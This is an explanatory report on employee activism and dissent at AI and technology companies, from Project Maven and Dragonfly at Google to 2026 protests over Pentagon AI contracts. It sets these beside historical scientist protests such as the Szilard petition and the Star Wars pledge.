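# Employee activism and internal dissent at AI companies

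## What counts as employee activism at an AI company

Employee activism is action that staff take, usually together, to change what their employer builds, sells or stands for, beyond their own pay and conditions. It became prominent at artificial intelligence (AI) companies in 2018, when Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that applied AI to drone footage. Since then, staff at large technology companies and at frontier labs (the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have signed letters, walked out, refused assignments, resigned, organised unions and lobbied governments. They have objected to weapons work, immigration enforcement, how OpenAI's board ran the company, and the pace of AI development across the industry.

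Employees are worth listening to mainly because of what they know. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that workers are often the only people close enough to an AI system to warn others before it does harm. Managers have obligations that their staff do not, above all to shareholders who expect a profit, and the two sides can disagree in good faith about whether a product is harmful.

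### Where the boundary runs

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of employee activism, as Reitz, Higgins and Day-Duro point out in *The do's and don'ts of employee activism*. Stoeber (2024), in *Cultivating dispersed collectivity*, emphasises the activist's position, describing insiders who try to change corporate practice and can mobilise colleagues better than outside campaigners can. Kessinger, King and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Employee Activism*, focus more on method and include both persuasive and disruptive tactics.

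Among works on AI, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) defines activism most broadly, counting issue-framing, standard-setting, private talks with decision-makers and the founding of new organisations along with boycotts and strikes. Its "AI community" includes academics, graduate students and campaigners as well as company staff. Under this definition, the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, is a central case. It is not employee activism in the narrower sense, because the researchers signed as members of a field rather than as staff of the companies whose products were at issue.

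Nedzhvetskaya and Tan needed a stricter rule because they were counting cases. They counted an action if at least two employees who saw themselves as a group with a shared cause took that cause to people outside the group. The cause had to matter to people who neither worked for the company nor had a financial stake in it. Management could not have started the action, and the participants had to work in the technology industry or have done so within the past year. More than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020 met the rule. Of these, 25 involved AI, including ten protests against specific contracts. They included only actions reported by a news outlet and searched only in English, so their count leaves out petitions that never leaked.

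Their rule includes some disputes that are mainly about pay, such as a 2014 campaign in which 550 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, wrote to Jeff Bezos about low pay and representation. This report treats that campaign as a labour dispute. It also treats as a labour dispute the letter that more than 600 laid-off Oracle employees signed in April 2026 to ask for higher severance and longer healthcare coverage (Bansal 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*).

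Some disputes concern both working conditions and what a company builds. Bansal also reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records how they use their computers, down to keystrokes, to train AI models. The programme affects working conditions because it monitors employees at their desks, and using the recordings as training data is also a question about what Meta builds. Meta's concession, a pause of up to 30 minutes at a time, addressed only the monitoring.

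Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing that the public or a regulator did not know about, and one person can do it alone. Activists make demands, which may reveal nothing new. They also often object to things that are legal, in which case there is no wrongdoing to report in the usual sense. Activism and whistleblowing overlap in practice because staff can hardly protest against a secret contract until somebody has leaked it.

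Ordinary internal disagreement is harder to separate from activism because most activism starts there. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe three steps: somebody identifies a harm, management decides what to do about it, and the staff respond. Arguing a case through the usual channels and accepting the decision is part of how a company should work. It becomes activism when employees band together to contest the decision. For *Speaking Up, Speaking Out, and Making Movements*, Kessinger (2024) interviewed employee activists who described their companies as open and their leaders as encouraging. They turned to collective action anyway because they found that individual, internal channels could not deal with social and moral concerns.

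The case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, shows how internal dissent can become activism. In 2020 Gebru submitted a paper critical of large language models for internal review, and the dispute over it was at first between a researcher and her managers. It became activism after Google removed her from the company, when Google workers and outside researchers protested collectively.

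### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual framework for sorting these actions comes from *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, in which the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or speak up and try to repair it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay and speak up when they could leave.

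Speaking up (voice) gives an organization more information than leaving (exit). Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a restaurant owner who knows what is wrong when a diner complains that the hamburger is overcooked, but has to guess when a diner stops coming. Someone who has spoken up can also still leave, whereas leaving rules out speaking up later.

A single quiet resignation from an AI company is pure exit. Managers learn little from a departure without a stated reason, and it falls outside the definition of activism. Such resignations may be common. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. A resignation that the leaver explains to colleagues and the press is different. Kessinger calls these "noisy exits" and found that activists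 amplified them through internal messaging tools and social media, sometimes laying the groundwork for later movements. Hirschman similarly thought the hippies' spectacular withdrawal from American society was closer to voice than the silent departures of earlier migrants.

Most other forms of employee activism are voice, or voice with some exit mixed in.

| Form | What staff do | Place between exit and voice |
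|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Sign a demand that circulates among colleagues and managers | Voice, in private |
| Open letter | Publish the demand | Voice, with customers and the press listening |
| Walkout | Stop work together for a few hours or a day | Voice, with a brief withdrawal of labour |
| Conscientious refusal | Decline a particular piece of work on moral grounds and keep the job | Exit from the task but not from the company |
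| Threatened mass resignation | Promise to leave together unless management gives way | Voice that depends on a credible exit |
| Union drive | Seek recognition, the employer's acceptance that a union bargains for them | Voice on a permanent footing |
| Court brief | Put their view to a judge in somebody else's case | Voice outside the company |
| Lobbying | Ask officials or legislators for rules or public action | Voice that goes over the employer's head |

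Voice takes more time and carries more risk than exit, and a policy won by protest benefits everyone who shares the aim, including those who kept quiet. By ordinary economic reasoning, most people should therefore leave the effort to others. Hirschman (1974), in a later article also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, offered an explanation of why they sometimes don't. When the public interest is at stake, the effort of taking part can become rewarding in itself. For example, customers who would switch brands over a food product's taste will complain if it is a health hazard. This fits the pattern at AI companies rather well, since many staff who could have quietly left over a military contract for other highly paid jobs have stayed and organised.

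Exit can also undermine voice, and Hirschman warned that this happens when an organisation's most valuable members leave. The warning applies directly to a lab whose most respected researchers resign on principle, because those who stay lose the colleagues managers were most likely to listen to. Whether to leave or stay is therefore a tactical question for activists as well as a matter of conscience.

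### What staff object to

Protests that take the same form can have different aims, so it helps to sort objections by target as well. The narrowest target is a single project, such as Maven, which staff want their employer to stop whoever the customer is. An objection to a customer is broader. In July 2018 two Microsoft employees brought their chief executive a petition to end the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and its signatories included about 500 of their colleagues. Some people who sign such petitions would object to selling that agency anything at all.

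Staff can object to what a customer may do with the product without asking the company to drop the customer. They argue for red lines, which are uses the company will not allow under any contract, and against "any lawful use" clauses, which let a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. A fourth target is control of the company itself. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Lastly, staff can try to influence law and public policy, as when the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

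The target of employee activism determines what would count as a concession. A company can drop a project and keep the customer, or keep both and write a limit into the contract. If employees want a change in the law, the company can only add its support.

### Who the staff are, and what they can see

"Staff" covers people in very different positions. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide AI workers into "designers", such as researchers and software engineers, and "trainers", who label data, do tasks the software fails at, or work under an algorithm's direction. Many trainers are contractors or gig workers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also identify three grounds on which workers claim a say: the system harms them, it is the product of their labour, or they know first-hand how it behaves. Trainers tend to cite the harm done to them, while designers mostly argue from the product of their labour, as in almost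 all the protests against military contracts that the paper lists. Sales staff in a cloud division may know the terms on which a customer gets a model, while the researchers who trained it know nothing about them.

The signatories of a petition don't represent the whole workforce. Belfield noted in 2020 that AI researchers and engineers disagreed about military work, and a colleague who doesn't sign a petition may be opposed to it, indifferent, afraid or unaware of it.

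Employees who build general-purpose models are especially likely not to know how their work will be used. An engineer on a missile programme knows what the missile is for, and the purpose of Maven, to analyse surveillance footage from drones, was almost as plain. But a model such as Google's Gemini can do office work for one customer and intelligence work for another. Under an agreement that Google reached with the Pentagon in April 2026, Gemini can run inside classified military networks, where the people who built it cannot see how it is used. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a public post by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which says that Google accepts that it cannot veto uses and will modify safety filters at the government's request. The contract says that the technology "should not be used for" domestic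 mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

In June 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. The air gap was not a weapon, but it was a separate piece of work that they could decline. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning has no comparable task to refuse, because the improvement can reach every customer. The researcher can still object to the contract, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know it existed. The same researcher conceded that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems. That worry is reasonable, but it is harder to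 rally people around a petition about a possible future use than one about a drone programme already under way.

When a model is general-purpose, more employees have a stake in its military use, since everyone who worked on it has contributed to whatever the military does with it. But its generality also strengthens management's position. Google can point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have accepted similar terms, and that refusing carries legal and business risks. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months.

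Two cases are hard to classify. A petition that the chief executive also signs, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did with *Pacing the Frontier*, is employee activism if staff started it and its success would constrain their own employer, though it is hardly dissent. A letter by former employees, such as former OpenAI staff, counts if the signatories left within about a year of signing or sign alongside current staff. Otherwise, it is outside advocacy by people with inside knowledge.

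### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

Belfield documents the events of 2018, as do Nedzhvetskaya and Tan. Most of the later entries draw on Nolan and Bansal, and the last draws on Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

- **April 2018:** About 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven; in June Google says it will not renew the contract.
- **June 2018:** Nine Google cloud engineers refuse to build the "air gap" security feature.
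- **November 2018:** Some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment and misconduct.
- **2021:** Google workers form the Alphabet Workers Union.
- **November 2023:** Most OpenAI employees threaten to resign unless the board steps down and reinstates Sam Altman.
- **February 2025:** Google drops its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.
- **Early 2026:** Anthropic rejects the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms; OpenAI accepts them, and at least one senior employee resigns.
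- **April 2026:** Close to 600 Google employees sign a letter against the classified Pentagon agreement.
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind staff in the UK vote to unionise, in a bid to stop military use of the company's AI.
- **28 July 2026:** Staff of several frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures.

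## How scientists and engineers objected to weapons work before AI

Staff who object to military AI usually believe that the people who make a technology share responsibility for its use. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, put this belief in writing eight weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) accepted that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries. They thought scientists could no longer do so with nuclear weapons, because the danger was so much greater and hardly anyone outside the project knew of it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan make much the same case for listening to AI workers.

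### The atomic bomb, 1944 and 1945

The seven members of the Franck committee worked at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, and most of their argument was strategic. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons. Even people who thought control was hopeless should oppose the attack, it argued, because early use would start the arms race sooner and shorten the American lead. The committee wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first, in a desert or on a barren island.

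Within days, four senior physicists who advised the government took the opposite position. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and cited an obligation to save American lives. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised.

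Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck committee who had helped start the project, then tried a moral appeal to President Truman. In his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war and drew 59 signatures in Chicago. He softened the demand to widen support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 others signed, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

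Secrecy limited how far the petition could spread. Most people on the project did not know they were building a bomb, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), so few could consider signing. The army stopped the petition's circulation at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site. At Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, Edward Teller chose not to circulate it. He later said that Robert Oppenheimer, one of the four advisers, had persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. In the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, counts about 152 signatures across the versions in the archives.

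Truman never saw any of them. Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, so on 19 July he gave the petition to Arthur Compton, another of the four advisers. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. It reached the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and an assistant put it in the secret file. An army captain explained the decision in a 1946 memorandum that Gest found in the archives. He wrote that the authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been free to express their views through their advisory panel. That panel had already endorsed military use. The army kept the petition secret until 1958.

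Delivery probably would not have changed anything. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Szilard did not expect to succeed and mainly wanted the scientists' objection on record.

Management also had a poll of staff opinion, and read it selectively. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported the votes of 150 people at the laboratory. Only 15% wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46% wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, while 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present. Nichols added the first two figures and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. It would be just as fair to add the second and third, which gives 72% in favour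 of a demonstration before full use.

The signers may have faced retaliation for their protest. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves was already looking for grounds to act against Szilard while the petition circulated. Two later lists in the archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, but some of them did not want to.

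Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in *Rotblat Account*, taken from an article he published in 1985, he says he asked to leave in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up. He says colleagues with similar doubts stayed most often because they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

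Rotblat's departure is the standard example of a scientist quitting on principle, but Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, though "no less noble". Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, relays Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. The head of the British team was in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and it suited him to lose a member who had refused to give up Polish citizenship. Both explanations can be true. Rotblat's exit could not influence his colleagues, because the security service forbade him to tell anyone the reason, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, through decades of campaigning with the Pugwash conferences, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

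### The research stoppage of 4 March 1969

Scientists who protested during the Vietnam War could speak openly, and many held permanent university posts. In December 1968, fifty senior faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including the heads of physics, chemistry and biology, signed the statement that became the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They opposed anti-missile systems, a larger nuclear arsenal and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and wanted to turn research towards environmental and social problems. They asked colleagues to stop work on 4 March for a day of discussion.

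The idea came from three physics graduate students, who had founded their own group the month before. Physics Today's *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (1969) reported that 40 or more campuses took part and that several thousand people attended at MIT. But MIT's press office said research there had continued at close to its normal level. The Michigan Daily reported that 80 of the 1,200 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory worked double shifts to protest the stoppage.

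Some opponents shared the organisers' worries. In a *Public Statement*, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias and 17 other MIT faculty members welcomed a critical look at the consequences of research. They objected to the work stoppage because it prejudged the questions under discussion and implied that MIT's research was antisocial, when they believed very little of it was. They also thought a one-day halt made no sense for work that takes years.

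In *Speaking Truth to Power*, the historian Audra Wolfe (2019) describes how students and faculty at MIT split over the target of a strike. Many professors were willing to criticise the government but balked at a strike that seemed aimed at their employer. They persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which robbed the strike of most of its force.

MIT changed its policy on weapons work. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported in October that the university would not renew its Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for the guidance systems of Polaris and Poseidon, the navy's nuclear missiles. The following May, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, MIT gave up the laboratory but kept another that did defence research. Wolfe argues that the administration considered forcing the laboratory off campus only after students began trying to storm the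 building, which suggests that the March protest did not prompt the decision. The weapons work continued after the separation, and Wiltshire, in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, found that nuclear guidance was still dominant at the independent laboratory in 1980. The protest's clearest result was the Union of Concerned Scientists, which continued after the war and later campaigned against Star Wars.

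### Polaroid and South Africa, 1970 to 1977

The Polaroid campaign resembles later protests at technology companies more closely than the other cases do, although it was not strictly about weapons work. The employer was private, the product had innocent uses, and the staff objected to a customer. Collective Action in Tech, a database of such protests, includes the campaign. Jovonna Jones recounts that in 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist, and Ken Williams, a photographer, noticed a sample South African identity card on a bulletin board at the company's headquarters. They found that the South African government was using Polaroid's products to make photographs for the passbooks it forced Black people to carry.

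They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and demanded that the company leave South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly and give its South African profits to liberation movements. When Polaroid refused these demands, they called for a worldwide boycott. The database counts only those two workers as involved, though Polaroid had more than 10,000 American employees.

As a compromise, Polaroid banned sales to the South African government, including its army and police, and promised better wages and training at its distributors, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. The company said it opposed apartheid and could do more against it by staying in the country, as Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* explains. Hunter and her colleagues wanted complete withdrawal and kept up the boycott.

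The company then retaliated against the organisers. *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971), a sympathetic account by one of the three students behind the MIT stoppage, quotes a memo threatening to dismiss any employee who publicly supported the boycott. Two weeks later Polaroid fired Hunter and Clyde Walton, a colleague from sales. According to the African Activist Archive, it also fired Williams, but Polaroid said he had resigned. The MIT professors had run no comparable risk, whereas Polaroid's staff had no union and could appeal only to the company's own officers.

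In 1977 a *Boston Globe* reporter revealed that Polaroid's distributor had been selling film to the South African government all along, in breach of the company's policy. Polaroid ended its business there that November, so nearly seven years after losing her job, Hunter got much of what she had asked for. The historian Eric Morgan argues in *The World Is Watching* (2015) that the affair also led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment campaigns. A very small group of employees had considerable influence, but only with help from outside campaigners and a newspaper.

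### The Star Wars pledge, 1985 and 1986

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. In spring 1985 its science office advertised for university researchers, received about 3,000 inquiries and called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with petitions, which were later merged into one pledge. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society. Physics Today reported that Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, who wrote the Cornell version, argued that Congress would treat every funding application as a scientific endorsement, even if it came with disclaimers.

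The pledge drew far more people than scientists' earlier protests. By October 1985 it had spread to more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Computer scientists at Berkeley issued their own *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). A year later the pledge's organisers counted nearly 7,000 signatures from faculty and graduate students. Because petitions miss people who don't sign, the Union of Concerned Scientists also paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one (Physics Today, 1986).

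A tenured professor who signed gave up a possible grant but kept a secure job. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories that worked for the Pentagon had more to lose, and they chose a milder protest. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), they expressed "serious concerns" about SDI. The attached biographies include those of Robert Wilson, a Nobel laureate, and Ken Thompson, co-author of the Unix operating system, both at AT&T Bell Labs.

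Some critics of SDI also criticised the pledge. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restricting university research or pressuring colleagues. Supporters of SDI also formed a group, but Physics Today counted only about 90 scientists in it.

There is little evidence that the boycott slowed the programme. The science office had enough interested researchers, and most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories, which the pledge did not cover. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan requested each year, but its budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1988. The organisers could reply that they had set out to persuade Congress and the public, and had never expected to leave the programme short of labour. By that standard they had some success, since nobody could go on claiming that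 scientists were overwhelmingly keen. It is much harder to establish whether this contributed to Congress's cuts to Reagan's requests, because legislators were also considering the budget deficit and arms control.

### Moral and technical objections

A moral objection to a weapon is that building or using it would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, while a technical objection is that it will not do what its backers promise. Many opponents of SDI held both views. The signers of the pledge called the programme "dangerous" and "of dubious scientific validity". These criticisms are compatible, because a shield that doesn't work can still provoke an arms race.

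David Parnas, a software engineer who had consulted for the US Navy for years and did not oppose defence work as such, made the best-known technical objection. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on battle-management computing, and he explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the attacker would design both and keep their features secret, so the programmers could not know exactly what to write. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war. Large programs always contain errors that come to light only in use, and a missile attack would be over before anyone could correct them. Parnas also considered the methods that SDI's supporters hoped would help, including artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness,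 and concluded that none would make the software trustworthy. He argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for relying on it, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail.

The remaining panel members disagreed. They accepted that the existing designs were poor, but thought the software would be feasible in a decentralised system whose parts could fight largely on their own.

The programme's managers had to answer Parnas's technical argument on its merits, and he was better qualified to judge it than they were. Technical expertise does not give a moral objection the same authority. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers had acknowledged this in 1945, when they said they had no special competence in politics and war.

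One weakness of technical objections is that more research may overcome them. SDI's scientific supporters said it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose the programme so early in its development. In a student editorial, *A Disquieting Refusal*, Nolan (1985) found it ironic that physicists, of all people, should declare something technically unfeasible. Parnas's argument was stronger than most because it held that the system could not be tested realistically, which better computers would not change. An engineer who objects to autonomous weapons only because current AI models make too many mistakes has a weaker position, and will need another reason if the models improve.

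## Protest against a project: Google in 2018 and 2019

The simplest demand staff can make is for their employer to stop one named project, because everyone can see whether the company has agreed. Google is the best test of this kind of protest. Between June and December 2018, it backed away from three projects that some of its staff opposed: Project Maven, the JEDI military cloud contract, and a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. Staff pressure explains the Maven decision well, the JEDI decision only partly, and the Dragonfly decision mainly in combination with leaks and an internal privacy dispute.

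### What Project Maven did, and how staff found out

The Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The first task was to build software that would help analysts with footage from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). The software used machine learning to detect vehicles and other objects, track their movements and flag images for a person to review. It did not fly drones or fire weapons, but what analysts saw in the footage could help the military decide whom to attack.

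Google joined the project as a subcontractor in 2017. Kowitt (2019) interviewed 32 current and former staff for *Inside Google's Civil War* and found that most employees heard nothing about it until the following year. But one of the protest's organisers, under the pseudonym Kim, told Tarnoff that objections began around September 2017. Employees from the cloud division, the AI teams and DeepMind raised their concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Kim said the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed these concerns. In late February 2018 the group described the project on Google's internal social network, and the news site Gizmodo broke the story in March.

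### The letter, the resignations and the academics

The group then helped write a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full. The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Much of their argument concerned Google's own interests, as they expected the contract to damage its brand and its ability to recruit. Greene had promised that the technology would not operate drones or launch weapons, but the signers replied that the military could easily use it for such tasks after delivery. They also thought that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not excuse Google's, because Google had a different history, billions of users and the motto "Don't Be Evil".

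The letter gained about a hundred signatures on its first night and had a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being allowed to ask the question was their voice. Kim thought his answer was true of Google but tone-deaf, and recalls that signatures jumped afterwards. The letter had more than 3,000 signatures by the time it reached the *New York Times* in April, nearly 4,000 in mid-May and almost 5,000 in the end. Google had about 88,000 employees that summer, so fewer than 6% signed.

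In May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of the employees believed that people rather than algorithms should do such potentially lethal work, and others believed that Google should do no military work. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One realised that they could no longer recommend the company to anyone. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that the contract felt like a betrayal.

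The protesters also had outside help. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a campaign group, launched a petition asking other technology companies to refuse Pentagon work too. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published a letter from academics asking Google to end the contract, to keep its technology and users' personal data out of military work, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Casilli (2018), one of the first signatories, reproduced the letter in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral studies, also signed. Kim believed the letter had a "massive effect", particularly on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.

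### The case for the military work

Google described Maven as "non-offensive". It said the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work, and that the contract was a trial on unclassified images. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have kept using without Google's help. The company complained that most people had signed the letter before it had a chance to explain, according to extracts from the *New York Times* in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

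Managers then held three two-hour meetings open to any employee, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Kim remembers staff hounding the executives and nobody defending them. But an attendee told Gizmodo that people spoke both for and against Maven.

Management's assurances became less believable in April, when the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon and part of Google's effort to win JEDI. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but Kim says the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Kim, an opponent of the project, calls the original assurances lies. The press reports were enough to make many employees doubt that Maven was a small, one-off job.

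Supporters outside the company appealed to national security, and an opinion piece in the *New York Times* argued that Google should continue work on Maven because it served American interests. Kim says the article won little support inside the company, even among colleagues who did not want to cancel the contract, because Google's workforce is international. Some employees came from countries where American forces had done great damage, and appeals to "our" military meant little to them.

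The best argument for Maven is that the military will fly drones whether or not Google helps, and that better image analysis could prevent deadly mistakes. The academics were more concerned that American forces had attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. They argued that better software would not make such strikes lawful or right, and they expected commanders to drop human review as they came to trust the system. Anyone who rejects the whole drone programme has reason to object even to a system that works perfectly, but people who think strikes are sometimes justified could still want Google to improve them.

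Officials later also accused Google of hypocrisy for turning down Pentagon work while planning to return to China. Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019) records a July 2019 hearing at which he quoted a warning by General Joseph Dunford, the most senior US military officer. Dunford had said that companies operating in China typically have to accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the Chinese military. Google's witness, Karan Bhatia, answered that the company did "barely any business in China". The investor Peter Thiel called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous", according to Pulse Nigeria, and President Trump promised to investigate. It was fair to ask Google's executives to explain both decisions, but the charge is much weaker against the protesters, because organisers such as Meredith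 Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, opposed both Maven and the Chinese search engine.

### Why Google gave way on Maven

On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not seek another contract for Maven when the current one ran out. The announcement surprised the organisers, some of whom had been losing heart. They had won less than they asked for, because Google could keep working on Maven until March 2019. The company also did not promise to forgo other military AI contracts, according to Common Dreams' *Following Worker Revolt, Google to End Drone Technology Contract with Pentagon* (2018). The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

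Pichai later played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI, though some of them were among the protesters. Staff pressure is the most likely main cause, although bad publicity and the academics' letter probably contributed, and a $9 million contract was cheap to give up. Google had defended the contract for three months and hoped it would lead to much larger ones, so it had a commercial reason to continue. But since February its employees had found out and objected, and their objections had attracted the press and the academics.

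Google answered the second demand on 7 June, when it published its AI Principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that the company had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years, so the protest may have affected their timing and content more than the decision to have them. Google set out seven objectives against which it would assess AI applications, among them social benefit, safety, privacy and accountability to people. It also listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

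- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, though Google would accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
- surveillance tools that breach international norms;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally accepted international law.

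Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its pledge was considerably narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the signers had asked for. It may not even have excluded Maven, since Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort footage for human analysts. The surveillance clause depended on norms that the document did not define. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence in Weapons, Surveillance*. Because the principles were public, employees could still quote them against the next project, and they did so within two months. Google dropped the clauses on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

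### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over censorship and the hacking of Gmail accounts. In spring 2017 it secretly began work on a new one, according to Gallagher (2018), *Google China Censored Search Coverage*. The app would have hidden results on subjects such as democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred employees knew about the project before Gallagher's first article exposed it on 1 August 2018.

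Other employees then searched Google's source code, most of which its engineers can read. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, wrote in The Intercept (2018) that they found a blacklist of search terms, including "human rights" and "Nobel prize", and code that linked searches to users' phone numbers.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month, objecting to the project's secrecy as much as its censorship. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine Are Just Doing As They’re Told* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the signers said they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. They wanted an ombudsman to assess the ethical issues, more openness about projects and "a seat at the table". Unlike the Maven signers, they did not ask Google to cancel the project.

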